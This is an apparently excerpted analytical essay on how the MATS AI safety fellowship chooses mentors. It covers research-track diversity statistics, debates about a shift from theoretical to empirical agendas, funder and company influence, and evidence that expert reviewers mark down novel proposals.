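|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
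| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. The low rate could be partly luck. If MATS had drawn 38 of the 86 names at random, interpretability would have got seven places or fewer about 7% of the time. But MATS had already announced that it wanted less mechanistic interpretability, so the low rate was probably deliberate. Advisors don't seem to have simply favoured their own fields, since six of the 12 worked on interpretability, the same number as worked on control, which was in the track with the highest acceptance rate.

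The effective number of tracks is one measure of how evenly a cohort is spread. It is one divided by the sum of the tracks' squared shares, so five equal tracks give 5, and a cohort with everyone in one track gives 1. MATS didn't publish this figure, but it follows from the counts. For mentors, it is 38² / (11² + 8² + 7² + 6² + 6²), or about 4.7. The same calculation gives about 4.8 for applicants and 4.4 for fellows. By this measure, choosing the mentors hardly narrowed the cohort. Dividing up the fellows narrowed it slightly more, because governance and agency mentors each got fewer fellows.

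These tracks are too coarse to show narrowing within them, though. If all seven interpretability mentors had worked on the same technique, the figure would still be 4.7. It also wouldn't change if MATS replaced a mathematician who studies what an agent is with someone who tests how chatbots negotiate, since both could belong to the agency track.

Kidd gave newer shares in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Asked about mentors, he put the current programme at roughly 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. These shares give an effective number of about 5.1 out of six tracks, or 4.7 out of five if security counts as governance.

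MATS has since started to sort people by research method. It describes Empirical, its largest track, as covering interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations, all done through machine-learning experiments. Regrouping the January 2026 shares this way puts about 70% of the programme in one track and lowers the effective number to 1.9. So a cohort that looks diverse by research question looks concentrated when sorted by method. For Summer 2026, MATS gave the total number of mentors but not the number in each track.

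Governance has a small share under either system. Kidd said in the same interview that the committee had historically given governance researchers relatively low ratings, even though many of its members worked on governance. He suspected that good governance research is harder to do. He also saw no need for MATS to compensate, because other fellowships specialise in governance and some are older than MATS. That division of labour is reasonable if the other programmes have enough places, and it means that MATS can favour some research areas without necessarily narrowing the field as a whole.

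### Funders, companies and prestige

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one reader argued that AI safety nonprofits lack the market feedback that companies get. They mainly respond to funders, AI companies and Bay Area prestige, which all tend to reward the same work. AI companies employ much of the field's talent, and their safety teams have high status. The commenter also thought that the dominant worldview at Open Philanthropy was close to Anthropic's, and expected people who build large organisations to drift toward research that the AI companies want or at least endorse. The commenter added that a sceptic could say this of MATS too, and ask why scarce charitable money should help extremely rich companies recruit.

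Kidd agreed that it's easy to "overfit on the most salient research agendas", especially when nonprofit funders and highly paid company staff are closely connected. His remedies were diversity picks and a committee of people who think differently. He expected overfitting to decrease as the programme grew, if MATS kept to these practices.

As MATS grows, each unusual bet takes up a smaller share of the cohort. One long shot is about 3% of a cohort with 38 mentors but only 1% of a cohort with 100. MATS may not use the extra places for such bets, though. If it fills them with the highest-rated applicants, and its advisors overlap with the experts its main funder consults, the larger cohort could have much the same agendas.

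Kidd also said that about 22% of all alumni work on AI safety at for-profit companies, and he estimated that about 2% work on making AI more capable at the leading ones. One commenter found the 22% figure alarming, though it's much lower than one would expect if MATS mainly recruited for AI companies. But knowing where alumni work doesn't reliably show which agendas they pursue, since a nonprofit can follow a company's research programme closely and a company team can work on something unusual.

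### From theory to experiments

The evidence of narrowing is better for theoretical work. One LessWrong commenter looked at five agency mentors in a recent cohort. Two worked on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks), one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, and only two were trying to work out the principles of agency itself. The commenter recalled six mentors doing roughly that in an early cohort, when MATS had fewer mentors overall, but wasn't sure which cohort it was. Although these numbers are small, a fall from six to two is large, and counting mentors by track would almost completely hide it.

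Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment, and replaced them with people working on easy but useless problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors. He called dropping them a tough decision that drew on feedback from past fellows and from the committee, which included experts in the two mentors' field. He said one of the mentors had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He also said that both do important research, and that he had offered to help them hire.

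The commenter confirmed that Kidd had the right two people in mind, admitted they didn't know the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered. But they didn't accept the committee as an excuse. They thought most of the alignment field had its priorities wrong and Kidd had a responsibility to do better. Kidd had already conceded that choosing the committee "necessarily entails some bias", and invited readers to nominate members.

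A better committee probably couldn't settle this disagreement. A panel of respected researchers will mostly reproduce what respected researchers think, which is the point of having one. Someone who believes the field as a whole is mistaken needs MATS staff to overrule the experts, but the staff are badly placed to do that if, as Habryka says, almost none of the staff are great researchers.

In the same thread, Habryka wrote that half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" by the end of a programme. He thought they contributed less to the field than the early fellows, though they might be better at machine learning. Kidd had cited rising ratings from mentors as evidence that fellows were improving. Habryka guessed that the ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill.

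Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He thought Habryka was really noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. He also thought that most mentors the committee rates highly do care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, which he called "a feature, not a bug".

Kidd and his colleagues divide researchers into types, including Connectors and Iterators. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of empirical work, and often found organisations. Iterators develop existing agendas through experiments. Kidd acknowledged that the share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen, but thought the number of such fellows had generally risen as the programme grew. He credited this rise to MATS's attention to research diversity when it picks mentors.

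He gave no counts, but the arithmetic is plausible. MATS grew from about 30 participants in summer 2022 to 98 in summer 2025, so the number of Connectors would have risen unless their share fell by more than about 70%. For example, going from six Connectors among 30 participants to seven among 98 would be an increase, even though their share would drop from 20% to 7%. The supply of new agendas probably depends on the number of Connectors, while their share affects what fellows learn from each other and what they come to regard as a normal project. Habryka doubted that these types capture anything important.

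A MATS mentor in the thread said the programme could unintentionally discourage Connectors because, even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from projects whose results are easy to show. Most of the projects at a recent poster session had struck this mentor as fairly shallow, so the mentor had picked fellows who would be happy to "just sit around and think" for the whole programme. One applicant's unsuccessful search for a mentor suggests a similar problem. The applicant, who had no technical background, wrote that it was incredibly difficult to find mentors who would supervise open-ended thinking about intelligence, because most seemed to want to test specific hypotheses.

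Employers also mainly wanted Iterators when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. But the resulting report suggested that training people to set agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more daily experimental work. If they're right, a programme that chooses mentors to suit today's jobs could be training people for work that will soon be in less demand.

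Kidd has his own argument for keeping slow theoretical agendas alive. He told The Cognitive Revolution that research plans that would take people decades might take far less time once AI systems do most of the labour, and that early human work makes these plans easier to hand over. He also criticised AI safety for having been "argmaxy", meaning that it put too much into whichever agenda looked best. But he thinks the field's central ideas are its best bets, and wouldn't want a strong Iterator to give up experiments to look for a new paradigm. The portfolio he describes therefore has a large conventional core and some long shots. The summer 2026 programme fits this description, since alongside the large empirical "megastream", MATS offered a stream on agent foundations and another at the Alignment Research Center, a small group that wants a mathematical account of how neural networks behave.

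### Do expert reviewers mark down new ideas?

Even advisors with no stake in the outcome might rate unfamiliar agendas too low. An experiment on medical research grants gives some idea of how large this effect could be. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 researchers at a US medical school to assess 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

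To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then ranked the proposals by the fraction of each one's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, the author's publication record and features such as length. This estimate comes from 689 scores, because the researchers had full information only about authors from the host university. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores, and the lower scores came mostly from the most novel fifth.

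If MATS's advisors penalised the most unusual agendas this heavily, an applicant who would otherwise have averaged 8.5 would get about 5.8. Under the Winter 2024-25 rule of thumb, that moves the applicant from automatic acceptance into the group from which staff choose diversity picks. Someone who would otherwise have averaged 7.5 would get about 4.8 and be rejected. Diversity picks would therefore let in some of the penalised applicants, but only those who would otherwise have had very high ratings. Adding advisors wouldn't help much, because averaging doesn't remove a tendency that most of them share.

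The 2.67 may not apply directly to MATS. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledged that very novel proposals might actually be worse on average. They also studied anonymous proposals in one area of medicine. MATS's advisors know who the applicants are and may give a respected researcher with a strange idea the benefit of the doubt, which would favor established theorists over unknown ones.

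The experiment also found that reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. This result is firmer, because the researchers did assign reviewers at random. They suggested that experts notice more of a proposal's problems. MATS's special attention to specialists in neglected areas could therefore work against those areas if the specialists are stricter than other reviewers and staff don't allow for it. For example, a 6 from the panel's only agent foundations researcher may be a better sign than a 7 from someone who works on evaluations.

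### Deference and insularity

Mistakes in choosing mentors do less lasting damage if fellows can recognise a weak agenda and leave it. In 2023, when critics worried that fellows would adopt their mentors' assumptions, MATS replied that one month into the in-person programme it required each fellow to write a research plan explaining the threat they were addressing, how their project would help and what they would do next. MATS also invited seminar speakers with opposing views, and tried to mix fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups.

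These are sensible measures, but MATS didn't report whether they made fellows more independent, and at least one similar measure seems to have lapsed. Simon Lermen, a fellow in the fourth and eighth MATS programmes, recalled having to take an online course on AI safety fundamentals before the fourth but not before the eighth. He thought Habryka's remark about fellows who couldn't explain existential risk was "sadly somewhat true", though most of the fellows he met were very concerned about the risk. Kidd said MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had engaged with them.

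Fellows may also hear a limited range of views because the whole field is fairly closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built their own system for training, funding and publishing, largely outside universities. Many of them live near each other in the Bay Area or London and are friends, colleagues or partners. The article argues that, as a result, their ideas get too little outside scrutiny and research gathers in a few clusters. One example it gives is mechanistic interpretability, where some academics who study language processing complained that newcomers ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

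The article mentions MATS only for its competitive admissions and its funding, and doesn't examine how the program picks mentors. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also MATS's main funder. If anything, this makes the criticism a little more credible, since the outlet was criticising the circle that funds it.

The criticism does apply to the advisory board, because MATS looked for advisors with experience in AI existential safety. Advisors can disagree strongly about control and agent foundations and still share assumptions that a statistician or a political scientist would question. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that most smart people are outside the AI safety ecosystem. A few outside reviewers might notice when a proposal repeats work from another discipline, although they would probably be worse at judging whether the proposal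 reduces catastrophic risk.

### A programme without its own research direction

Lermen's complaint was almost the opposite of narrowness. He wrote that MATS doesn't seem to have a real research direction and might do better with a strong researcher in charge. His example was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has very definite views about which alignment work is worthwhile. Lermen guessed that Soares would remove 80% of the mentors and shrink the programme to 10 to 20 people. He wasn't sure this would work, and saw a risk of putting all the resources into the wrong direction.

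MATS can't fully satisfy both Lermen and the people who want more variety. A strong leader could back an agenda that the committee undervalues, but would also drop most of the others. This seems unwise for the field's largest programme, since no other could easily take in that many displaced mentors. A strong leader makes more sense for a small fellowship, where a mistake would do less harm.

There's some evidence that MATS can correct its course without such a leader. One LessWrong commenter criticised the programme around the time of the Winter 2023-24 cohort, when by their estimate a third to a half of projects were in mechanistic interpretability. They thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that work, deferring to a particular group of senior researchers, without the skills to judge whether it was useful. MATS then moved away from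 mechanistic interpretability, and the commenter's opinion of the programme rose "a fair amount".

The change was large. Interpretability had featured in 52% of that cohort's final presentations. If 52% of the fellows worked in one of five tracks, the effective number of tracks was at most about 3.0, even if the rest were spread evenly. A year later it was 4.4. But MATS staff began the correction and announced it before the advisory board existed, so it is little evidence of whether the board would catch the next imbalance. And by January 2026 interpretability had risen again, from 18% of mentors to about 26%, if Kidd's figures count mentors in the same way.

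Applicants MATS turns down can also mentor elsewhere. Kidd told Haimes that MATS isn't trying to be "gatekeepers necessarily", and he refers strong rejected mentors to other programmes. The two mentors at the centre of the "real problems" argument had both received a lot of support from PIBBSS, a fellowship now called Principles of Intelligence that favours more speculative research. SPAR runs remotely, allows part-time work and pays no stipends. When Kidd compared it with MATS in 2025, it had accepted about 300 participants in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He would bet that SPAR participants' average research impact is significantly lower than that of MATS fellows. A rejected agenda can therefore still attract new people, but they may have less time and support. Kidd didn't say how many of the mentors he referred had found a place.
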